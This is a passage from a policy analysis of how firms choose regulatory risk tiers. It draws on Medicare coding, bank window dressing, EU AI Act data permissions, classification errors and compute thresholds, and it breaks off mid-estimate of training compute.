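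The two groups behaved much alike before 2016, but afterwards the banks near a threshold cut their year-end derivatives significantly more than the others. Naylor and colleagues attribute a drop of about 30 trillion euros in the face value of privately traded derivatives to the scores. That is around 5% of the world total and half of the usual year-end fall. The response is large given that this face value makes up less than 7% of a bank's score. The evidence on short-term lending against securities suggests a similar effect but is weaker.

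Some banks ended up in a lower tier. Naylor and colleagues report a study by Garcia and colleagues, who compared European banks' year-end scores with estimates for the neighbouring quarters. Garcia and colleagues found that between 2014 and 2020 up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements than they would otherwise have had, and three of these avoided designation altogether. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end figures, according to the trade publication The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”*.

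The banks in these studies chose their tiers strategically without misreporting anything. Those that merged did become larger, and those that cut their derivatives in December did hold fewer at year-end, when the rule measured their holdings. The window-dressing banks were in the right tier under the rule, even though their year-end figures made them look safer than they were for most of the year.

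### What predicts the direction

In the payoff model from the previous section, a firm overstates its risk only if the higher tier is worth more to it than the duties cost. Conditions for this are nearly ideal in Medicare Advantage, because the benefit is cash and there are almost no duties. MedPAC found that in 2022, 5.7 million of the diagnoses that counted towards insurers' payments came only from health risk assessments. These are check-ups or home visits, sometimes based on what patients say about themselves, and no doctor or hospital treated the patient for the condition in the same year. The 20 most common diagnosis categories bring in an average of about $3,400 a year each. A company that wants prestige cannot expect its reputation to keep rising in proportion to the risk it claims, the way an insurer's payments rise with added diagnoses.

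Banks paid to become too big to fail when that status lowered their borrowing costs, then started trimming their systemic-importance scores once a high score meant holding more capital. The comparison is loose, since "too big to fail" was only a perception and the 2008 financial crisis changed much else about banking. Still, it suggests that the same kind of firm can go from wanting a higher tier to avoiding it when the duties attached to it change.

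A second predictor of overstatement is whether the assessor gains from the result. Insurers need doctors to record diagnoses, but a doctor on a fixed salary has little reason to search for more. Some insurers therefore send doctors a form listing suspected conditions and pay them for completing it, or for each diagnosis they submit. Others buy the medical practice. Meyers and colleagues, in a working paper that MedPAC cites, tracked patients whose doctors joined practices owned by companies that specialise in such arrangements. The patients' risk scores were 25% higher after two years and 35% higher after five, although they used no more care. Geruso and Layton also found more intensive coding of diagnoses where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated.

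Subjective criteria make overstatement easier. The diagnoses that CMS has had to remove from the formula often leave room for judgement. Angina, a kind of chest pain, was recorded 2.5 times as often in the most intensively coded fifth of private contracts as in traditional Medicare. Insurers also reported uncomplicated diabetes less often than traditional Medicare did and the complicated forms far more often, much as the hospitals in Dafny's study had used the top code in each pair. CMS responded by paying the same for all three levels of diabetes.

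The new formula dropped about 2,000 diagnosis codes, according to Adler and colleagues. MedPAC calculated that the gap between private and traditional risk scores in 2024 was 8.8 percentage points smaller under the new formula than under the old one. Much of that reduction is automatic, because a diagnosis that no longer counts cannot raise a score. It will take more years of data to see how far insurers replace the lost codes with others. The formula for patients who have just had a kidney transplant uses no diagnoses, so insurers cannot raise those payments by recording more.

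Objective criteria did not stop the banks, however. Supervisors can check the figures that make up their scores, so the banks changed their business for a few days instead of misreporting it. A measurable threshold may well reduce false claims, but a company can still change its business to cross it, and the regulator then has to judge whether the change is real and how long it will last.

These cases offer the least evidence about the last predictor, audits. For payments up to 2017, CMS audited about 5% of Medicare Advantage contracts a year and checked 201 members in each. The insurer had to repay only what it had wrongly received for those members. One round of 37 audits recovered $13.7 million. In the payoff model, both the chance of detection and the penalty were low, so widespread overstatement is unsurprising. But neither Dafny nor Geruso and Layton compared organisations that faced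 frequent audits with others that faced few, so we can't infer from their results how much additional audits would have helped.

Organisations can respond differently to these conditions. In 2024, about 16% of Medicare Advantage members were in plans that coded so lightly that the flat cut left the plans underpaid. Eight organisations under the same rules had average risk scores more than 20% above the level in traditional Medicare.

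### Where the comparison with AI fails

Overstated risk would be harder to detect statistically in AI, first because there are fewer cases. Medicare Advantage has about 35 million members, and Dafny could draw on a fifth of all Medicare hospital stays over seven years. Naylor and colleagues had only 70 banks, but they had quarterly figures for each over more than a decade. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and each releases a few a year. If one overstated a model's risk, a statistician would have trouble distinguishing that from an unusual model or an unusually cautious safety team.

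AI companies also do not get paid per case. The company with the CV database would file its product once, and no authority would pay it for each additional risk it listed. It would also have to take on the duties of the high-risk tier, whereas a Medicare insurer takes on no such duties when it records a diagnosis. Both differences make overstatement less attractive than in Medicare. An insurer can also exaggerate gradually, one diagnosis at a time, while the company would have to claim a whole tier.

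Overstatement would be hard to measure even in a larger AI market. Geruso and Layton could compare private plans with a programme in which diagnoses hardly affected payment. Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a listed system faces the same tiers and duties, so there is no similar group of providers with nothing at stake in how they label their systems. There is also no equivalent of the laboratory tests that Oseran and colleagues used. A blood test can show whether a patient's kidneys are failing, but the line between a tool that searches CVs and one that selects candidates is partly a matter of interpretation.

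The Medicare findings apply best to AI tiers that depend on a provider's own description, such as the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act. Compute thresholds are more like the banks' scores, because a developer near a threshold can change how much compute it uses for training.

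## What does the EU's high-risk label allow that lower tiers do not?

The original AI Act gave only providers of high-risk AI systems legal permission to use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in those systems. This is probably the clearest case in AI law of access to data that depends on a risk tier. In July 2026, days before the permission was due to take effect, the EU extended it to the other tiers.

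### Why a bias test needs sensitive data

Suppose the company with the CV database worries that its search function overlooks applicants from an ethnic minority. It takes 2,000 similarly qualified applicants, 400 of them from the minority, and finds that a typical search returns 28% of the 2,000. The company can't tell from this overall rate whether the search is biased. If it also knew each applicant's ethnicity, it might find that the search returns 30% of the majority and only 20% of the minority.

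Deleting ethnicity from the CVs would not solve the problem, because other details can stand in for it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) gives an example based on a real audit of the Dutch student grants agency. In the example, the agency uses an algorithm to find students who falsely claim to live away from their parents, based only on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home. To find out whether any of these is a proxy for ethnicity, the agency has to compare it with the students' actual ethnicity. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), reports the same argument about hiring algorithms.

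The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally bans the use of "special categories" of data. These include four of the six grounds on which EU equality law forbids discrimination: disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The company can therefore test its search function for bias by age or gender under the ordinary privacy rules, but it needs an exception to test for the other four.

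Explicit consent is one exception, but it often doesn't work. Consent may be invalid if applicants don't feel free to refuse, and *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that many people might refuse anyway. Suppose 800 of the 1,600 majority applicants agree but only 40 of the 400 minority applicants do. The gap of 10 percentage points would then have a margin of error of about 13 points, compared with about 4.5 points with everyone's data, so the company couldn't tell the gap from chance. The people who agree may also differ from those who refuse, which a larger sample wouldn't fix.

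Most of the other relevant exceptions require a basis in a specific EU or national law. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that allowed organisations to use sensitive data to correct bias.

### What Article 10(5) allowed

Article 10(5) of the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The Act requires these providers to examine their data for bias and take suitable measures against it, and the permission was meant to let them do so legally.

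The permission to use sensitive data to correct bias came with six conditions. The provider had to show that other data, including anonymised or synthetic (artificially generated) data, would not work. It had to put technical limits on reusing the data and apply up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes. Only authorised staff bound by confidentiality could have access, and the provider had to document that access. It could not pass the data to anyone else. It had to delete the data once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended, whichever came first. It also had to record why it needed sensitive data.

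The use of the data also had to be "strictly necessary". Van Bekkum considers this hard to meet, because the EU's Court of Justice interprets it as requiring the least intrusive measure that works. A company with 200,000 CVs would probably have to test only a sample of them. It would also have to specify in advance which biases it was looking for and how the data would help, which is difficult when methods for preventing discrimination are still immature.

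On van Bekkum's reading, the permission was also limited to bias in the datasets used to train, validate and test a system. A provider could not use it to look for bias that came from the algorithm itself or from how customers used the product, or to keep monitoring a finished system. It did not extend to "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system, such as an employer with a hiring tool.

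### A company near the boundary

Under Article 10(5), the maker of the CV database could have used the data for the ethnicity test only if the search function made the tool high-risk, however worried the company was about bias. A company that wanted the data therefore had some reason to prefer the higher tier.

Falsely claiming the high-risk tier to get permission to process ethnicity data would have been legally risky, though. The permission applied only to providers of systems that really were high-risk under the Act, whatever label they had chosen. If the tool was exempt, the company would have been processing the data illegally, and GDPR fines for that can reach 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act has no procedure for reviewing overstated risk, but a data protection authority could have punished the company for processing the data.

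The result also depends on whether providers may decline the exemption for minor tasks, which is still unclear. If they may, a company with a plainly exempt system could have stayed in the high-risk tier and used the data legally, classifying its system strategically without making any false statement.

In either case, the company would have gained only if the permission was worth more than the cost of the duties. Suppose it expects an ethnicity test to save it 60,000 euros in discrimination claims and lost customers. If it already meets most of the high-risk requirements and meeting the rest would cost 50,000, it gains 10,000 from the higher tier, before any penalty. If compliance would cost 400,000, it loses 340,000. Only companies that were already nearly compliant, or that could lose a great deal from a biased product, would have had reason to seek the higher tier for the permission alone.

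### How the EU separated the data from the tier

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) argued that AI systems outside the high-risk tier can also discriminate, so the public interest in correcting bias extends to them. It presented its proposed change as a way to make it easier to comply with data protection law.

The Dutch dating app Breeze shows the problem with the old rule. Breeze suggested matches based partly on what similar users had liked, which can put users from some ethnic groups at a disadvantage. In September 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the company was both allowed and required to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. But dating is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 10(5) would not have let Breeze use ethnicity data to make that adjustment. IAPP noted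 that a bank using AI to assess mortgage applicants could have relied on the article.

The European Union's amending regulation replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems keep the permission, with the same six conditions. Its second paragraph extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions and may look only for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. One example in the recitals is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences.

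| Who wants to use sensitive data | Allowed by the original Article 10(5) | Allowed by Article 4a | Duty to look for bias under Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | No | Yes | No |
| Provider or deployer of another system | No | Yes | No |

The deletion took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 10(5) was originally due to apply, so high-risk providers never had exclusive access.

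The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the extension in principle in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They reasoned that no list of high-risk uses can include every system that might harm people. But they warned of abuse and wanted the permission limited to cases where the possible harm from bias was serious enough to justify using such data.

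They also objected that the Commission's draft had dropped the word "strictly". The draft required only that the use of the data be "necessary" for high-risk providers and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. The final text restores strict necessity for both groups. It also lists the kinds of bias that count, but sets no separate threshold for how serious the bias must be.

Disability organisations were more hostile. In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes*, the European Disability Forum objects that companies and public bodies will often decide for themselves when they need sensitive data and how much of it to use. An employer could decide that its software may be biased and use that as a reason to process data about disabled applicants without asking them.

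This objection points to a different kind of exaggeration. The old rule gave a company that wanted sensitive data a reason to overstate its system's tier, but the new one gives it a reason to overstate the chance that the system is biased. That claim places a much smaller burden on the company because it doesn't bring the high-risk duties. The company must still write down why it needed the data, and data protection authorities can check those records, but EDF doubts that a ban on reusing the data will have much effect if nobody checks them.

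### What high-risk providers keep

High-risk providers may still have a small legal advantage. Under the GDPR, an organisation that wants to use sensitive data needs both an exception to the ban on processing it and one of the general legal grounds for processing any personal data. Article 4a gives everyone the exception, but not necessarily the general ground.

Van Bekkum thought the most plausible ground for high-risk providers was their legal duty to examine their data for bias. Other organisations have no such duty, and Article 4a explicitly does not create one. A private company with an exempt system would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, which means telling people about the test and letting them object. If many objected, the sample could become unrepresentative, as it can with consent, though probably less so because people who do nothing stay in the sample.

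The EDPB and EDPS had warned that the draft did not make clear whether legislators meant to require everyone to look for bias. They asked legislators to state any such requirement explicitly. The final text explicitly states that legislators did not intend one.

Even this advantage doesn't seem to be available yet, because providers of hiring tools can't rely on the duty to examine data for bias until it applies to them in December 2027. Legislators have already made Article 4a available to these providers so that they can prepare.

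The lower tiers' permission may be broader in one respect. The permission for high-risk providers still refers to the duty concerning datasets, while the permission for everyone else doesn't mention datasets. If courts adopt van Bekkum's narrow reading, the maker of an exempt CV database could use ethnicity data to look for bias in the search algorithm itself, but the maker of a high-risk ranking tool could not. This difference is probably unintended, since the recitals call for the same limitations as before.

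### Sandboxes and real-world tests

Two other permissions in the Act are connected to the high-risk tier. The first concerns regulatory sandboxes, supervised programmes where a company develops and tests an AI system with an authority's help before selling it. Systems don't have to be high-risk to enter one. Inside a sandbox, Article 59 lets developers reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. For example, a developer might train a system to detect a disease using records that a hospital collected to treat its patients.

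Article 59 depends on the tier indirectly, because the data must be necessary for meeting one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and an exempt system doesn't have to meet them. The system must also serve a substantial public interest in an area such as health, the environment, energy, transport or public services, so a hiring tool for private employers would normally fail the test in either tier.

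The maker of minor health software might have more reason to claim a higher risk. But it would have to make that claim to the authority supervising its work in the sandbox, which would be well placed to notice the exaggeration. The 2026 regulation did not change these conditions and gave member states until August 2027 to have a sandbox running.

The second permission, Article 60, is explicitly for high-risk systems. It lets providers test them on real people outside a sandbox before the systems meet all the Act's requirements. The provider needs an authority's approval for its testing plan and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent. A test can normally last up to six months and be extended once. Article 60 originally covered only the uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring. The EU has now extended it to AI in products such as toys and medical devices, and a new Article 60a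 lets member states allow similar tests for vehicles and aircraft. The European Commission had expected wider testing to help the car industry in particular.

Article 60 only relaxes a restriction that the high-risk tier itself imposes. A high-risk hiring tool must meet all the requirements before it goes on sale, and Article 60 lets its provider test it before then. According to the definition that Osborne Clarke reproduce, such a test doesn't count as placing the system on the market. The maker of an exempt CV database can already let a few recruiters use it, as long as the maker follows privacy law and other general rules. It would gain nothing by calling the database high-risk to qualify for Article 60.

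### The CE mark

The CE mark is more closely tied to the high-risk tier, because under the AI Act it means that a system meets that tier's requirements. An exempt CV database does not have to meet them, and general EU product law forbids putting the mark on a product unless EU law requires it.

The CE mark would add the most visible prestige to software sold on its own, such as a hiring tool, which would ordinarily have no CE mark without the AI Act. A toy or medical device normally needs the mark under its own safety law, whatever the tier of the AI inside it, so a high-risk classification would add little prestige that customers can see.

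A company also takes a risk if it puts the mark on a plainly exempt tool, because an authority can treat this as a formal breach and order the company to correct it. This gives authorities one way to act against overstated risk, but it is a weak deterrent if the company only has to remove the mark, and an authority would first have to notice that the tool was exempt.

A company can also get part of the benefit honestly. The Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct under which providers of systems that are not high-risk apply some or all of the high-risk requirements. The maker of the CV database could follow the requirements on data quality and documentation, skip those it finds too expensive, and tell employers exactly what it has done. A false high-risk claim would then add only a familiar mark. That mark may be worth very little to a large employer with its own lawyers, though a small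 employer might just look for it.

### Has anyone sought the label for these reasons?

There seems to be no documented case of a company seeking the high-risk label to get sensitive data, testing rights or the CE mark. This is weak evidence that the incentive is unimportant, because the rules for classifying systems don't apply yet and the data permission exclusive to high-risk systems never took effect. The closest case is Breeze, a dating app company that had to correct bias but was outside the high-risk tier. Breeze could not have entered the tier by exaggerating its risk, because a dating app isn't a high-risk use, however dangerous the company says it is.

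Few companies are likely to seek the high-risk label for permission to use this data. The permission covers a single task and ends once the provider has corrected the bias, whereas the high-risk duties last as long as the system is in use. The provider cannot sell the data or use it to improve the product in other ways. The Act also requires a high-risk provider to address any bias it finds, which could cost far more than the test.

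Article 4a has removed most of the remaining incentive. In the earlier example, the ethnicity test was worth 60,000 euros to the company, which could run it only in the high-risk tier. Now the company can run the test in either tier. Suppose the clearer legal ground for high-risk providers would save it 5,000 euros in lawyers' fees. Even if the remaining duties cost only 50,000 euros, the company would lose 45,000 by choosing the higher tier for the sake of the data.

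## In which direction do organisations err when they classify their own systems?

Nobody has measured how often organisations place their AI systems too high or too low under the EU's AI Act. There are no filings to check yet, and the main study of people using the Act's categories did not count errors by direction. The little evidence from rules already in force, mostly American, suggests that organisations understate their systems' risk. But those rules offer almost no reward for a higher tier, so overstatement could hardly have shown up under them.

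### How a provider arrives at a tier

A provider classifies its system by answering a series of questions. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) turned these questions into a web questionnaire, which two legal experts checked. The provider first establishes whether the Act covers the system. The Act does not cover, for example, a system that has no connection to the EU or serves only military purposes. The software must also be an AI system as the Act defines it, which roughly means that it infers its outputs instead of following only fixed rules, and it must not be intended for a banned practice.

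The provider then checks the two routes into the high-risk tier, which are regulated products and the Annex III list of uses. If the system is on the list, the provider goes through the four grounds for exemption and then checks for profiling, which rules out any exemption. Most of this is easy for the company with the CV database, because its software infers skills from free text, isn't banned, isn't part of a regulated product and is meant for recruitment, which is on the list. Its classification depends only on whether it meets one of the grounds for exemption and whether it does profiling.

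Ignorance can lead to errors in either direction, depending on how much of the Act the provider has read. A company that has never heard of the Act does nothing, which has the same effect as claiming the lowest tier. A company that finds recruitment on the high-risk list and doesn't read on to the exemptions files its system as high-risk. A provider has to know the rules fairly well before it can wrongly claim an exemption, since it must justify the claim in a written assessment. The European Union simplified the database entry for exempt systems in 2026 but kept the assessment requirement.

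### Products that look alike

The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification were meant to settle the hard cases. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, later extending the deadline to 23 July, according to the privacy software vendor Secure Privacy (2026). It apparently had not adopted a final version by early December. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), expected the Commission to consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and to hold another round of comments before adoption.

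Several of the draft's examples concern products that a customer could barely tell apart, such as two versions of software that writes job descriptions. The European Commission would exempt software that only turns the tasks and required qualifications supplied by a recruiter into text, because that is a narrow procedural task. Software that works out the qualifications itself from a brief description of the job is high-risk, because the qualifications affect who can get the job. A provider could move from one tier to the other with a minor software update.

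Providers can also overlook some of the people their systems profile. A tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions could be exempt, because detecting patterns in past decisions is one of the four grounds for exemption. But if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and loses the exemption, even if it never assesses an applicant.

Some providers may not realise that they are on the list. The Commission counts a platform that ranks self-employed people for consumers as a recruitment system, because the ranking affects who gets work. A start-up that helps households find a plumber could easily think that the employment rules don't apply to it. Other providers may wrongly think they are on the list. The recruitment category excludes advertisements that present a company as a good employer but don't relate to a vacancy, and job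 advertisements placed according to the content of a web page rather than who is reading it.

The draft isn't always consistent either. The Commission treats sole traders as natural persons even in their business dealings, and scoring the creditworthiness of natural persons is a high-risk use. Yet in one of its examples, software that scores the owner of an unincorporated business is not high-risk if it uses only business data. A provider could reasonably classify such software in either tier, and nobody could confidently call the choice an error.

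The table lists some beliefs a provider might plausibly hold and the error that each would cause under the draft.

| Mistaken belief | The Commission's reading | Resulting tier |
|---|---|---|
| A person makes the final decision, so the system is exempt | Human involvement does not change what a system is for | Too low |
| Each module is exempt, so the whole product is | Modules that together influence a decision about a person count as one system | Too low |
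| Ranking plumbers for consumers is not recruitment | Selecting self-employed people for work is on the list | Too low |
| The system is used in education or employment, so it is high-risk | Only the specific uses listed within each area count | Too high |
| Someone could misuse the system for hiring, so it is high-risk | The intended purpose does not include misuse | Too high |
| Scoring the credit of companies is high-risk | Only scoring natural persons is on the list | Too high |

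Treating human involvement as enough for an exemption is probably the most tempting of these mistakes, because it is partly right. The Commission accepts that what people do with a system's output can help show that the system's task is only preparatory. But requiring a recruiter to approve a ranking does not alone make the ranking tool exempt.

The tier's name is another source of error. "High-risk" suggests that providers should judge how dangerous their system is, but the Commission doesn't want a separate assessment of danger. A system that doesn't materially influence the decision can be exempt even if it carries some risk. Engineers may therefore classify a harmless-looking tool too high because they worry about it, or a well-tested ranking tool too low because they trust it.

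The draft guidelines interpret the exemptions narrowly, which makes the higher tier more attractive to providers who are still unsure how to classify their systems. Secure Privacy expects that a company whose classification contradicts the guidelines will need to defend it with documented reasons. Freshfields thinks the guidelines will leave companies much less room for interpretation.

Most of the technical standards for the high-risk duties have not been published, so a company that classifies its system as high-risk to be safe doesn't yet know exactly what it would have to do. Providers therefore cannot easily compare the cost of compliance with the risk of claiming an exemption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management.

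### What practitioners found difficult

Schnitzer and colleagues tested their questionnaire on 78 practitioners at an industrial company with more than 100,000 employees. The researchers watched 11 practitioners each classify one of their own AI projects over a shared screen. The other 67 used the questionnaire alone and then answered a survey. As they worked, the questionnaire recorded how long they spent on each question and which explanations they opened. All 78 worked without the company's lawyers, to approximate conditions at a small firm or public body.

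The observed practitioners struggled most with legal terms. Many found it hard to say whether their software was an AI system at all, or whether it was a "safety component" of a product. An engineer who knew that term from the EU's machinery rules could give a confident but wrong answer, because the AI Act defined it differently. Among the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about regulated products, which requires knowing whether any of 20 EU laws applies and whether that law requires an outside assessment.

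Two of the projects show how a system could be classified too high or too low. One practitioner's software estimates the voltage in local electricity grids. Electricity supply is critical infrastructure, which is on the Annex III list, but according to Freshfields, the Commission counts such software as high-risk only if it is a safety component, and excludes tools that only provide information. Someone who considered only the link to electricity would classify it too high. Another practitioner's software checks video from trains for signs of a brawl. Its purpose seems to be protecting passengers, and a developer who thought of it only as video analysis could classify it too low.

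When Schnitzer and colleagues asked about banned practices, several participants thought about how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for, and this often led to misclassification. The paper doesn't give the direction of these errors, but they were probably upward, because imagining misuse should make a system look more dangerous than its intended purpose does. It is uncertain whether people make the same mistake about the high-risk tier.

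The paper doesn't report an accuracy rate or the number of errors in either direction. It mentions an earlier study by Hanif and colleagues that focused on the accuracy of people without legal training, but that study used a draft of the Act. In the newer study, half of the observed group felt confident classifying a system with the tool alone. Their confidence is a poor measure of accuracy, especially since people can misread a term without noticing.

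The practitioners had little reason to exaggerate or understate anything, since the high-risk rules did not yet apply. The study is therefore fairly good evidence of honest error, but no evidence about deliberate misclassification. It is also weak evidence about caution, because Schnitzer and colleagues noted that people who were unsure might go on with an answer that could be wrong, while people who face a fine may be more careful to choose the safer one.

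The EU has since addressed some of these difficulties. The Commission published guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025, after the researchers had collected their data. The 2026 amendments rewrote the definition of a safety component and removed most machinery from the Act's direct scope, leaving the machinery rules to set equivalent requirements. Practitioners at an industrial company might therefore do better today. None of the 11 observed projects was a hiring tool, so the study provides little evidence about companies like the one with the CV database.

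### Why honest mistakes may lean upward

The number of errors in each direction also depends on how many systems are truly high-risk. In the best-known attempt to estimate this, the German institute appliedAI classified 106 corporate AI systems under a draft of the Act in 2023. It put 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% in a lower one, and could not decide about the remaining 40%, so the true high-risk share in this sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because legislators had not yet settled the exemptions, and appliedAI chose the systems itself. Still, it suggests that even specialists found a large share of systems hard to classify.

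If 200 of 1,000 systems were truly high-risk and every provider had a 10% chance of getting the tier wrong, providers would place 80 systems too high and only 20 too low. Of the 260 systems labelled high-risk, 31% would not belong there, even though no provider had chosen the label out of caution or to gain a benefit.

The right test for bias is to compare error rates rather than the number of errors in each direction. In this example, providers misclassify 10% of the high-risk systems and 10% of the others, so they show no bias. An inspector would still find four times as many upward errors as downward ones, because there are four times as many systems outside the high-risk tier. If providers misclassified 5% of the high-risk systems and 20% of the others, they would be biased upward, perhaps out of caution or because they benefit from the higher tier. To calculate those rates, someone would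 have to classify a representative sample independently, including systems whose providers filed nothing.

### American rules already in force

New York City's law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, gives a better idea of what happens when organisations classify their own systems and have something to lose. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use certain hiring software to have it tested for bias by an independent auditor, to publish a summary of the results and to notify applicants. The employer decides whether its software is covered.

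The city's criteria leave employers a good deal of room to decide whether they are covered. The law applies to software that an employer relies on alone, weights more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the software's score as one factor among several can therefore decide that the law does not apply. That argument would not work under the EU's draft guidelines, where software is high-risk if it appreciably influences who gets hired.

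Few employers have acted as though the law applied to them. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 and the required notices from 13. If the law covered all 391, fewer than 5% of covered employers had published an audit.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such software, and others may have used it in a way that the city's criteria exclude. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer is exempt, mistaken or hiding something. An employer with an unflattering audit also had a reason to decide that it wasn't covered.

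An official audit suggests that at least part of the silence was non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on how the city had enforced the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These cases could involve any of the law's requirements, so they don't show how many companies wrongly thought they were exempt. But the gap between the two reviews suggests that official findings can greatly understate non-compliance.

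However, New York's experience cannot show whether companies would overstate their risk. Being covered brings an employer an audit bill, possibly embarrassing figures and almost no benefit, so the payoff model predicts that employers will strategically understate their risk but not overstate it. That seems to be roughly what has happened in New York.

US federal agencies also classify their own systems. A 2024 White House policy required them to decide whether each use of AI affected people's rights or safety and, if it did, to test and monitor the system. In the inventories published that December, agencies reported 1,757 uses and placed 227, or 13%, in this upper tier. In April 2025 the White House replaced the separate rights and safety labels with a single category, "high-impact AI".

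The counts don't show whether 13% was too many or too few, since no independent reviewer classified the same uses. But the policy gives agencies a weaker incentive to misclassify than New York's law gives employers. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required safeguard for a particular use, for instance if it would seriously obstruct the agency's work. An agency that finds the safeguards too burdensome can therefore classify a system correctly and ask for a waiver, while a private employer in New York can avoid the audit only by staying outside the law's scope. If agencies used waivers freely, they could classify their systems correctly and still protect few people.

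### Legal ways down

An organisation can understate its system's risk without making a false claim. Yew and colleagues describe what they call avoision, conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and group its forms by how much of the Act a firm escapes.

The most complete way to avoid the Act's requirements is to stay outside its scope. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce similar crops that did not legally count as genetically modified. An AI company might similarly put a person between the software and its output, and then argue that the result is not an autonomous machine-based system. Yew and colleagues call this a human veneer. It may do little to protect anyone, because people tend to rely too heavily on software's advice.

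A firm that can't avoid the Act might still try to fit into one of the exemptions, such as those for scientific research and open-source models. Japan similarly used a research exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. A firm that doesn't qualify for an exemption can try to move into a category with lighter duties, for example by keeping its system out of the high-risk tier or making another company the legal provider.

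The European Commission has anticipated some of these moves. Its draft treats a product split into several modules as one system if the modules together influence a decision, to prevent companies from avoiding the tier through design. The same applies to AI agents that work together. The CV company could not claim that its search module remained exempt if it also sold a separate scoring module that used the search results. These provisions show what officials worried about, which is weaker evidence than a record of what companies did.

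Many of the moves in the taxonomy would not be classification errors. If a company removes the ranking function from its software to qualify for the exemption, the lower tier is correct. An auditor who checked only whether each label was accurate would find no errors, even if companies had redesigned half the products on the market to avoid the high-risk tier.

Yew and colleagues set out to study how firms reduce their regulatory burden, so the absence of upward moves from the taxonomy is not evidence that companies don't make them. One of their examples includes a firm that temporarily wanted the more heavily regulated label. Chrysler had designed its vehicle as a light truck to avoid stricter environmental rules, but light trucks were subject to an import tax. It therefore imported the vehicles as passenger cars, then removed the rear seats to make them light trucks again. The company chose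 whichever category was cheaper at each stage and had no general preference for a higher or lower one.

### Ignorance, caution or strategy?

Of the three causes, ignorance has the most direct support. Schnitzer and colleagues watched practitioners misread terms when the practitioners had no obvious reason to prefer a particular answer, and the EU conceded that its old definition of a safety component could put systems in too high a tier. Ignorance can cause errors in either direction. A small company without a lawyer is probably more likely to miss the Act altogether and end up in too low a tier, while a company that knows the list but not the exemptions is more likely to end up in too high a one.

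It is plausible that organisations err on the side of caution and classify their systems as higher-risk than they are, but nobody has documented this in this setting. The EU's rules encourage such caution, while the cost of meeting the high-risk duties discourages it. Caution would probably come mainly from large companies that have lawyers and already meet most of the duties, but this can't be tested until December 2027 at the earliest.

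The only evidence that organisations misclassify their systems strategically is of classifying them too low, and it is circumstantial. New York employers had a reason to stay outside the law's scope and very few published an audit, but that could be partly because some had nothing to audit. There seems to be no documented case of an organisation placing an AI system in a higher legal tier to gain something from it. Borderline systems that providers file as high-risk, such as searchable CV databases, would be a better place to look for one than the total number of high-risk filings, which honest mistakes alone could inflate.

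## Do developers stay below compute thresholds or seek to cross them?

Public data do not show developers shrinking training runs to stay below a compute threshold or enlarging them to cross one. Either would be hard to detect in these data, because few models are close to any threshold and outsiders have to guess how much compute most models used. The leading developers have exceeded the EU's threshold by a wide margin, most likely because larger training runs made better models, not because they wanted a particular legal tier.

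### Counting the operations

For a standard language model, a developer can estimate training compute (C) with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. To predict each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the model takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

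In 2024, the oil company Saudi Aramco announced a model with 250 billion parameters, trained on seven trillion "data points". If each data point is a token, the training compute was 6 × 250 billion × 7 trillion, or 1.05 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold of 10^25. This estimate comes from *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of models released up to March 2025.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The table applies this method to Mistral Large, a French model that reportedly cost less than 20 million euros to train. At 1.90 euros an hour, 20 million would pay for about 10.5 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Only Mistral knows what percentage of their top speed the chips achieved. At 30%, the total would be 1.12 × 10^25 operations,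 which is above the threshold, but at 25% it would be 9.4 × 10^24, which is below it.

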